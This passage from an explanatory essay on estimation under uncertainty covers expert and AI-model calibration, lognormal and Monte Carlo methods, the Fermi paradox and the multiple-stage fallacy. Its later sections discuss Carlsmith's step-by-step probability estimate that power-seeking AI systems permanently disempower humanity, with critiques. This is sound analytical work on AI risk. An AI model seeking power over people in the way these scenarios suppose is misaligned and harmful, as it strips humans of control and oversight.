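They also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group average gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they were outliers and others hardly did. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group may have been wrong. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability.

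In a separate check, the researchers altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and spotting an altered number is easier than producing a correct one.

Murray's team lists several things that the method can't do:

- It can't establish that the estimates are right. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers want to compare their predictions with controlled experiments and data on real attacks.
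- It probably underestimates risk where rare attacks cause most of the damage, because the ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack and not the spread of individual ones.
- It favours types of attack that have happened before.
- It leaves out some links between factors. For example, more criminals may attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed.
- It hasn't been shown to work for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market.

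They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The method can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

### AI models as estimators

AI models cost far less than a panel of experts, but their ranges, like people's, tend to be too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about quantities reported in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a collection of older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79% of its ranges containing the truth, followed by Grok 4 with 76% and GPT-5.4 with 75%. The lowest score was 62%.

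Those figures are higher than the 30% to 60% typical of people, although the questions were different and the models could look things up. Newer models generally did better than earlier ones from the same company, so models released since may do better still.

The models did worst on large numbers. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most scored below 65% and several below 50%. Almost every quantity in an estimate of a digital workforce is above 100,000. GPT-5.4's score also fell from 75% to 68% when the researchers asked for a range without specifying a 90% range.

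Results were much worse when models had to estimate statistics from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 400 questions about health, personality and pay, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The wording may be part of the reason, because some questions asked for a "95% confidence interval", which a model could take to mean the small sampling error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help. In a small trial, web search made two of the better models less accurate.

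Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges by calculation. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each, divided the model's error by the width of its range. They then found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed. If that value is 2, each corrected range should extend twice its original width on either side of the best guess. The correction assumes that new questions resemble the ones set aside, which is hard to know for an unprecedented quantity.

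A wide range from an AI model can still be unreliable. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* reports a test in which eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet seven of the eight models did worse than randomly chosen ranges. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) also found every tested model overconfident when predicting dates.

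Another way to judge an AI estimate is to find how much data would give an equally good one. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six older models give full distributions for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, and compared them with estimates from a few random records. On average, a model's distribution was about as good as an estimate from five records.

The models' usefulness depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini beat an estimate based on five records on 74% of the health questions but only 37% of the job questions. Combining the model's distribution with real data usually gave a better answer than the data alone. However, the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and changing the instructions made little difference. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) found similar variation, with a model's knowledge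 worth at least 590 observations for predicting who owns a home but possibly as few as 41 for predicting who drinks.

### AI panels

Researchers have also put AI models through the panel procedures. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of amounts were up to 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI panel's. The AI panel sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense because the more capable one could also solve all the easier problems.

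Lorenz and Fritz ran a full Delphi with AI models in every role, including facilitator. They first tested single rounds on questions with known answers, asking five simulated experts to predict how often AI systems succeed at hacking tasks. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the average prediction was off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But across the three sets of tasks, the experts' individual ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the tasks, the predictions were little better than noise.

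Five simulated experts do not provide five independent opinions. On the ransomware questions, answers from different characters on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's feedback, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An estimator who wants a range of opinions should therefore use models from different companies and their answers from before the discussion.

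The main advantage of an AI panel is that researchers can question it and run it again. In the ransomware study, AI panels estimated a lower ransom than the figure for attacks without AI. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the briefing: the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The result, $165,000, is the average per successful attack, but the question was about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

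## Combining the ranges into one answer

Once every parameter has a 90% range, the estimator has to combine them into one range for the answer. A common shortcut is to calculate the answer twice, first with the ends of the ranges that make it smallest and then with the ends that make it largest. For the digital workforce, 10 trillion tokens a day divided by 8 million tokens per workday gives 1.25 million workers, and 100 trillion divided by 240,000 gives 417 million.

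Combining the extremes gives a range of 1.25 million to 417 million, which is too wide. There is a 5% chance that tokens per day are below 10 trillion and a 5% chance that a workday takes more than 8 million tokens. If the errors are independent, both happen only one time in 400. The range therefore has about a 98% chance of containing the answer, and the excess width grows with each added parameter. FlowingData's *an uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) warns against combining extremes and against treating each unknown as an exact average. It is better to turn each range into a distribution and combine the distributions.

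### Turning a range into a distribution

A 90% range settles only two points on a distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles. The estimator still has to choose the shape.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetrical about its midpoint. Its 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations, so dividing the width of the range by 3.29 gives the standard deviation. This shape suits sums of many independent parts, such as a city's daily water use, but not a wide range for something that can't be negative. For example, fitting a normal distribution to a range of 0.24 million to 8 million tokens per workday gives a midpoint of 4.12 million and a standard deviation of 2.36 million, which implies a 4% chance that a workday takes fewer than zero tokens.

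A lognormal distribution is a bell curve over the logarithm of the quantity. Its values are always positive, and the true value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. It suits products of several positive quantities, which includes most estimates of unknown scale. Vivarium's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for health modellers, suggests checking that the best guess is close to the square root of the product of the low and high ends. For a range of 2 to 8, a lognormal fits a best guess of 4, while a normal distribution is a better fit for a best guess of 5.

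Sometimes an expert gives only a median and a high end. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* gives a formula for this case: raise the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median to the power 0.608. With a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100, the result is about 4, so the true value has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of four of the median.

A share, such as the 44% of OpenAI's chips that run models, can't exceed 100%, so a lognormal could give impossible values. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1. Users of Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet for uncertain numbers, can create one by typing a proportion. Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains that "1 of 5" and "200 of 1000" both centre on 20%, but the larger count gives a narrower distribution. In the simplest version, the 90% range is 1% to 53% for "1 of 5" and 18% to 22% for "200 of 1000".

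Heavy-tailed distributions make extreme values much more likely than a bell curve does. They suit estimators whose worst misses have been very large, or parameters that a surprise could change completely. A lognormal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true value lies more than twice as far from the middle, on a log scale, as the ends of the 90% range. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, gives a chance of about 1 in 55 for the same 90% range. But a quantity with such tails on a log scale has an infinite mean, so the estimator has to set an upper limit or use the median.

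### The digital-worker sum by hand

When every range is lognormal and the calculation only multiplies and divides, a pocket calculator is enough. Here is the digital-worker estimate, assuming independent errors:

1. Take the logarithm (base 10) of each end. Tokens per day run from 13 to 14, and tokens per workday from 5.38 to 6.90.
2. Find the midpoints. They are 13.5, or 31.6 trillion tokens a day, and 6.14, or 1.39 million tokens per workday.
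3. Subtract one midpoint from the other, because dividing numbers means subtracting their logarithms. The result is 7.36, or about 23 million workers.
4. Find the half-widths, which are 0.50 and 0.76 orders of magnitude. Square them, add them and take the square root: √(0.25 + 0.58) = 0.91.
5. Convert 0.91 back into a factor, which is about 8. Dividing and multiplying 23 million by this factor gives a 90% range of about 2.8 to 186 million.

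The squares of the half-widths add up to the square of the answer's half-width, even though one parameter divides the other, because an error in either parameter is as likely to raise the answer as to lower it. If the errors are linked, the calculation is different.

### The median and the mean

The 23 million is a median. For a lognormal, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here s is 0.91 / 1.645 × 2.303, or about 1.28, so the mean is 2.25 times the median, or about 51 million.

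The mean is higher than the median because multiplying a number by some factor changes it by more than dividing it by the same factor. A workforce eight times the median is 163 million workers above it, while one an eighth of the median is 20 million below. The true number has only a 26% chance of exceeding the mean. More than a third of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which is the part the estimator knows least about.

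The mean is the right figure when a cost or benefit grows in proportion to the quantity and the decision-maker cares about the average result. For example, an electricity company that earns a fixed amount per digital worker and makes many such investments should use 51 million to calculate its expected income. The median is the right figure for someone who wants an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

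Many decisions depend instead on the probability that the workforce exceeds a particular size. The probability that it is larger than that of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people, is 97%. The probability that it exceeds 100 million is 12%, and a planner who has to prepare for a very large workforce should use that figure instead of the median.

People who work with single numbers can multiply the means of independent quantities to get the mean of their product. But dividing one mean by another does not give the mean of the quotient, as *Making better estimates with scarce information* points out. Mean tokens per day is about 40 trillion, and mean tokens per workday is about 2.4 million. Dividing the first by the second gives 17 million workers, which is a third of the true mean and below the median. The true mean is higher because some plausible workdays take very few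 tokens, and these produce very large workforces.

### Why Epoch AI's median is lower

The published median of 7 million is about a third of the 23 million found here, although both calculations start from the same evidence. Tokens per day account for a factor of 1.7 in that gap, because Epoch AI's blended median was 19 trillion, compared with the 31.6 trillion used here.

The remaining factor of about 2 comes from the number of tokens in a workday, which is about 2.7 million in the published figures. The hand calculation uses 240,000, the thinking-speed figure, as the low end of a single range, which lowers the midpoint to 1.39 million and so raises the estimated number of workers.

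The hand calculation also gives a narrower range, with a high end 66 times its low end, compared with 750 times for Epoch AI's range. The inputs probably explain some of the difference. Using the wider workday range from the bins, 140,000 to 20 million, gives a median of 19 million workers and a range from 1.2 million to 290 million. That high end is almost the same as the published 300 million.

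### Monte Carlo simulation

The hand method stops working when a calculation includes sums, shares or blends of several estimates. For example, when ChatGPT's tokens are added to those of other companies' software, the distribution of the total has no simple formula, even if both parts are lognormal. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by drawing random values for each estimate.

For the digital workforce, a computer might first draw 18 trillion tokens a day and 3.1 million tokens per workday, then divide the first by the second to get 5.8 million workers. The next draw might be 52 trillion and 0.6 million, which gives 87 million. After 5,000 draws, the computer sorts the results. The 250th lowest and 250th highest are the ends of the 90% range, the 2,500th is the median, and the average of all 5,000 is the mean.

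Guesstimate, a spreadsheet created by Ozzie Gooen, does this with cells that can hold ranges as well as numbers. According to Guesstimate's *monte carlo simulations*, it makes 5,000 draws for each uncertain calculation. In Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates, writing "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal distribution with those numbers as the ends of a 90% range. Dividing "10 trillion to 100 trillion" by "240,000 to 8 million" in Squiggle therefore reproduces the hand calculation.

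With 5,000 draws, the median for the digital workforce is typically within about 2% of the exact value. More draws shrink this error, but they don't make the ranges more accurate.

### Why an empty galaxy should not be a surprise

The best-known case in which distributions changed a conclusion is the Fermi paradox. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

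In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses. They start with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

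When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, because the product becomes tiny when several factors happen to be small. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But a few crowded galaxies produce most of that average, and the median is only about 9.

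The result depends on all the stars sharing the same unknown chance. If each star's chance were drawn separately, the high and low draws would average out over 100 billion stars, and the galaxy would almost certainly contain life. But the ranges describe uncertainty about one set of factors shared by every star, so adding stars does not reduce it.

The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961, multiplies seven factors to give N, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy that people on Earth could detect. Published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100.

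Sandberg and his colleagues first used this disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They collected the published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, and multiplied them. Repeating this many times gave a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of the results were below one (uncertainty interval 27% to 52%). About 10% were below 10^-10, low enough that humans would probably be alone in the observable universe.

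Published guesses are a poor guide to the truth because people who doubt that aliens exist rarely publish estimates. But this bias should make the results too optimistic about aliens existing, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the galaxy could well be empty.

### The ranges for the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues then set their own ranges. For six of the factors, they used log-uniform distributions, in which every order of magnitude within the range is equally likely and values outside it have zero probability.

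| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life begins | Calculated from a very uncertain rate |
| Share of those that develop intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
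| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The estimate for the origin of life multiplies the time available, the volume of suitable material and the rate at which life starts in a given volume. The time could be anywhere from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because life may need a thin film on warm rock or an unusual concentration of chemicals.

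The rate is the most uncertain of the three. If life requires a molecule with 100 units in the right order, and there are four kinds of unit, the chance of getting it in one random try is about 10^-60. If it requires 200 units, the chance is about 10^-120. A modest uncertainty about the molecule's length therefore makes the rate extremely uncertain. The first step may also have been much easier than a random search. Protein folding, for example, is much faster than a random search because evolution has selected proteins that fold quickly.

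Taking all this together, the three researchers gave r, the number of times life starts on a habitable planet, a lognormal distribution with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The share of habitable planets with life is then 1 − e^(−r). When r is far above one, nearly every habitable planet has life, and when it is far below one, almost none does.

The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance that N was below one was 52%, which Sandberg and colleagues use as the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. Strictly, the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−N), but using that formula changes the result by only about 1%. The chance that humans are alone in the observable universe was 38%.

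A rough hand calculation shows where the 52% comes from. The product of the six factors other than the origin of life has a median of about 3,000 civilisations. There is a 47% chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in 3,000, which brings N below one. There is also a 50% chance that life is common, in which case the other factors still leave N below one about 10% of the time, adding 5 percentage points.

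### Updating on the silence

These figures describe what someone should have expected before looking at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to reduce their confidence in values of N that would probably have led to a detection. The size of the update depends on what people think they would have seen at each value of N.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
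|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Failing to find signals barely changes the estimate, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy. The absence of alien settlers changes it a lot, but only for someone who believes that civilisations would spread between stars and that people would recognise the signs. If people may have systematically missed the evidence, the estimate lies between its values before and after the update.

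The silence also lowers the median share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most a factor of about two. The wider a factor's range, the more an update can move it. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, unless the uncertainty about the origin of life is less than seven orders of magnitude.

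### Objections to the range for the origin of life

Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and got a 48% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, instead of 52%. The results probably differ because Lumina used a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. Lumina also couldn't reproduce the update on the absence of settlers, so the 99.6% deserves less trust than the 52%.

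Lumina's main objection is that the range is implausibly wide. Even in the narrower version, the middle half of the distribution runs from 2 × 10^-15 to 4 × 10^14 origins of life per planet. We can therefore conclude little more from the model than that life begins almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

Under milder assumptions, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls to 17% if life begins on exactly 16% of habitable planets, and to 23% if that share follows a beta distribution with a mean of 9%. Either chance is still high enough to make the lack of any sign of other civilizations unsurprising.

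The claim about the observable universe fails under the same change. If 16% of habitable planets have life and every other factor is at the bottom of its range, N is about 10^-6, but the claim requires N to be below 10^-10. The 38% chance therefore depends entirely on the wide range for the origin of life.

Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes an argument from the astronomers Kipping and Lewis for an "almost everywhere or almost nowhere" distribution. An unknown substance added to many vessels of water will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none. They argue that life, likewise, should arise on nearly all similar planets or nearly none.

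Brewer made a related point in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008). Giving equal confidence to every possible share of planets where life begins, from 0 to 1, seems neutral but implies only a 0.1% chance that the share is below one in a thousand, and nobody knows enough to be that sure. But admitting ignorance does not settle how wide the distribution should be. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Lacki used a distribution that spreads confidence over even more orders of magnitude, which gave only a 15% chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe.

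The only direct evidence is that life on Earth began early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. He calculated that this timing is at least 13 times more likely if life starts quickly on planets like Earth than if it starts slowly. His calculation accounts for the possibility that intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, in which case observers could exist only where life began early. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also finds odds above 10 to 1, but it argues that this selection effect should not count. Kipping cautions that the date may be wrong and that planets like Earth may be rare.

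Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that an early start cannot rule out very low rates. Once the rate is low enough, lowering it further hardly changes the probability of an early start, given that life started at all. The timing therefore counts about equally against a chance of one in a million and a chance of one in 10^30. Brewer and colleagues do rule out rates so low that observers would probably not exist anywhere. Someone who begins at 99 to 1 in favour of a slow start would still give it a probability of 88% after applying Kipping's odds.

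Sandberg and colleagues begin with even odds that life rarely starts, so the same evidence changes their model more. Applying the 13 to 1 likelihood ratio cuts that chance from 50% to 7%. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls from 52% to about 16%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to between 5% and 6%.

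## Conditional steps and linked parameters

Multiplying the chances of two events gives the chance of both only if the events are independent. Suppose a town has rain on 30% of days and flooded roads on 10%, and the roads flood only when it rains. Multiplying 30% by 10% gives a 3% chance of both on the same day, but the true figure is 10%, because every day with a flood is also a rainy day. The correct calculation multiplies 30% by the conditional probability of a flood given rain, which is one in three, to get 10%.

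A forecast that needs several events to happen follows the same rule at each step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain like this to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

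| Step, by 2070 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
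| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith writes that his figure for the fourth step is as high as 65% because he assumes that the second and third have happened. Someone who is sure that developers will be able to build such systems can change the first figure to 100%, which raises the answer to 7.9%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised. He had already called his numbers unstable. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

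### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying the six gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Fortune (2016) reported that in early January he was still giving Trump, who went on to win the nomination, only a 12% or 13% chance.

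One surprise proves little, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, make the stronger criticism that the other candidates faced similar hurdles, so the same reasoning would give each of the 17 a 1.6% chance. Those chances add up to only 27%, but they should add up to 100% because one of the candidates had to win.

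In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, uses Silver's forecast to illustrate a general mistake. When the essay was posted, Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25% for the remaining two stages. Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to make three errors, all of which push the answer down.

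The most important mistake is judging a later stage without assuming that the earlier ones happened. Suppose there was a 20% chance in 2015 that Trump's support was solid, giving him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that it was fragile, giving him a 40% chance. Before the race, his overall chance of passing each stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, as Silver thought. But every success is evidence that the support is solid. The conditional chances of the six stages are therefore 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%, and their product is 11%, seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%.

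These inputs are invented, and others would give different answers, but they show that a forecaster can be right about each stage viewed separately and still greatly underestimate the overall probability. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver's post-mortem suggested that he should have started with a probability of 10% to 12%.

Even people who know about this error find it hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. Yudkowsky's harshest example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman combined about 30 probabilities. One reader pointed out that they implied only a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become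 a large and successful industry, and that would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival.

The second error is to forget that the outcome can happen without every listed stage. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate leaves out such cases. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that lack one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two to account for these possibilities.

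The third is reluctance to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, all ten will happen 82% of the time. A forecaster who thinks 98% is overconfident and gives each step 80% gets 11%. Someone who wants a low answer can keep adding steps. The market's 74% for Trump required roughly 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and Yudkowsky notes that those figures would have sounded overconfident from a forecaster who had no market to cite.

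### Replies, and the opposite error

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss any multi-step estimate without finding a mistake in it. They could not see these errors in Kaufman's work, and he had already published a revised version that left out the steps he thought were nearly certain. One commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters used multi-step estimates all the time.

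Carlsmith replies that a short argument or a direct guess can hide how many conditions an outcome depends on. Some outcomes do require many, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. People asked for a direct guess are prone to the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Breaking the story into steps counters this. Multi-step forecasts have rarely been tested, so nobody knows which bias is usually larger.

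Listing alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. If a disaster could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. A forecaster who thinks 1% is too extreme and writes 5% for each gets 40%. Routes that share a cause tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than it would be if they were independent.

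People can disagree about whether steps should be joined by "and" or "or". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He thinks survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right. His own argument for catastrophe has three steps, with chances of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Using fewer steps explains only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of it comes from Soares's view that safe systems will be very hard to build and that failure to build them would be fatal.

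### Checking a chain

A forecaster can test a chain by estimating the same outcome with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The 20% step replaces the last three steps of the longer version, which multiply to 25%. The shorter chain therefore did not give the higher number expected under the fallacy. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent, and he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. A better test is to give the short version to somebody who has not seen the long one.

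Another check is to state each step the other way round. Someone who gives the fifth step 40% is also giving a 60% chance that people keep control after AI systems have done more than $1 trillion of damage. If only one of these figures seems reasonable, the estimate needs more thought. Before judging a step, it also helps to write down why the earlier ones might have happened.

The most informative check is to estimate the whole directly and compare that with the product of the steps. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, to estimate Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median for all six happening was 1%, five times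 as high. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that someone builds human-level AI by 2070.

Multiplying medians could produce a gap like the one between 0.2% and 1% even if the forecasters conditioned each step correctly. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The medians multiply to 4%, although two of the three forecasters' own estimates multiply to 18%. The 6% is harder to compare because that question allowed 130 more years and did not require the same six steps. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, partly because their record on long-term questions is less proven. He also regards the last step, where their estimate was far below his, as mostly a matter of ethics.

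### Ranges on the steps: "Dissolving AI Risk"

The probability of each step in a chain is itself uncertain, and Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that allowing for this greatly lowers the estimate. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone builds human-level AI, had no 2070 deadline and excluded cases where people deliberately tell an AI to cause a catastrophe. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

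Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with published guesses about alien civilisations. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results, which is found by averaging on a logarithmic scale.

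The typical result is low because one low answer pulls down the whole product and a high answer can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't change that.

But a typical value is the wrong summary of an uncertain probability. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses and one that lands heads 40% of the time. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses it once, the chance of heads is the ordinary average, about 20%, while the geometric mean is 2%. Anyone who offered bets on heads at the odds implied by 2% would lose heavily. Similarly, if the simulations correctly describe someone's uncertainty, that person's probability of catastrophe is the mean of the simulations, which Bates puts at perhaps 15%.

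The comparison with alien civilisations no longer holds here, because the simulations produce different quantities. Sandberg and colleagues' simulations produced numbers of civilisations, and the average number can be high even when there is a high chance of none. Each of Bates's simulations produces the probability of a single event, and the average of those probabilities is the probability of the event.

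Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", because it draws each step's answer without regard to the others. Suppose half of the respondents say 90% for both of two steps and the other half say 10% for both. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 25%, while keeping each person's answers together gives 41%. The geometric mean is 9% either way, because the average logarithm of the product is the same however the answers are paired. So the 1.6% doesn't depend on whether the answers are independent, but the mean and the share of results below 3% do. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the true mean is higher than the simulated one.

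The 1.6% also depends on Bates's decision to change any answer of 0% to 1% in order to convert the probabilities to odds. If the replacement had been 0.1%, each of these answers would have lowered the final figure by about 5%. The spread of results is still useful for planning. If the risk is either very low or very high, research to determine which it is could be more valuable than preparing for something in between.

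### Linked errors in the digital-worker range

Amounts can depend on one another, just as events can. Dividing 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day by 0.24 to 8 million tokens per workday gave a 90% range of 2.8 to 186 million digital workers, assuming the errors in the two estimates were independent. If the errors are linked, the range could be much wider or much narrower.

Model size may link the two parameters. If GPT-5 is larger than Epoch AI assumed, each token takes more computing, so OpenAI's chips generate fewer tokens a day. A larger model may also need fewer tokens to finish a task. Both parameters would then be lower than expected, and the errors would partly cancel when one is divided by the other. An enthusiastic estimator links the parameters in the opposite way, by choosing a high figure for tokens per day and a low one for the tokens needed to do a workday's tasks.

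If the errors fully reinforce each other, the highest token supply always goes with the shortest workday, and the 90% range is 1.25 to 417 million. If they fully offset each other, the ends are 100 trillion divided by 8 million, which is 12.5 million, and 10 trillion divided by 240,000, which is 42 million. For cases in between, let a and b be the half-widths of the two ranges in orders of magnitude (0.50 and 0.76), and let r be the correlation between their logarithms. The half-width of the answer is

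√(a² + b² − 2rab)

| Link between the errors | r | 90% range, millions of workers | Mean, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offset | 1 | 12.5 to 42 | 24 |
| Partly offset | 0.5 | 4.9 to 107 | 35 |
| Independent | 0 | 2.8 to 186 | 51 |
| Partly reinforce | −0.5 | 1.8 to 288 | 75 |
| Fully reinforce | −1 | 1.25 to 417 | 108 |

The median is 23 million in every row, but the link changes the mean and the chance of a very large workforce. Few estimators could defend a precise value of r, so it is easier to model the cause of the link. A simulation can draw the size of the model first, then draw tokens per day and tokens per workday from distributions that depend on that size.

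### Networks and question trees

A Bayesian network records links of this kind in a diagram. Each uncertain thing is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to any node that directly depends on it. Every node has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete set of outcomes.

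Carlsmith's third and fourth steps make a small example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for both rests on one idea, that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because it helps to achieve them. He thinks nobody has established a version strong enough for the argument. In a network, this idea is a node with an arrow to each of the two steps. Suppose a reader gives the idea a 50% chance of being true, and gives the steps these probabilities:

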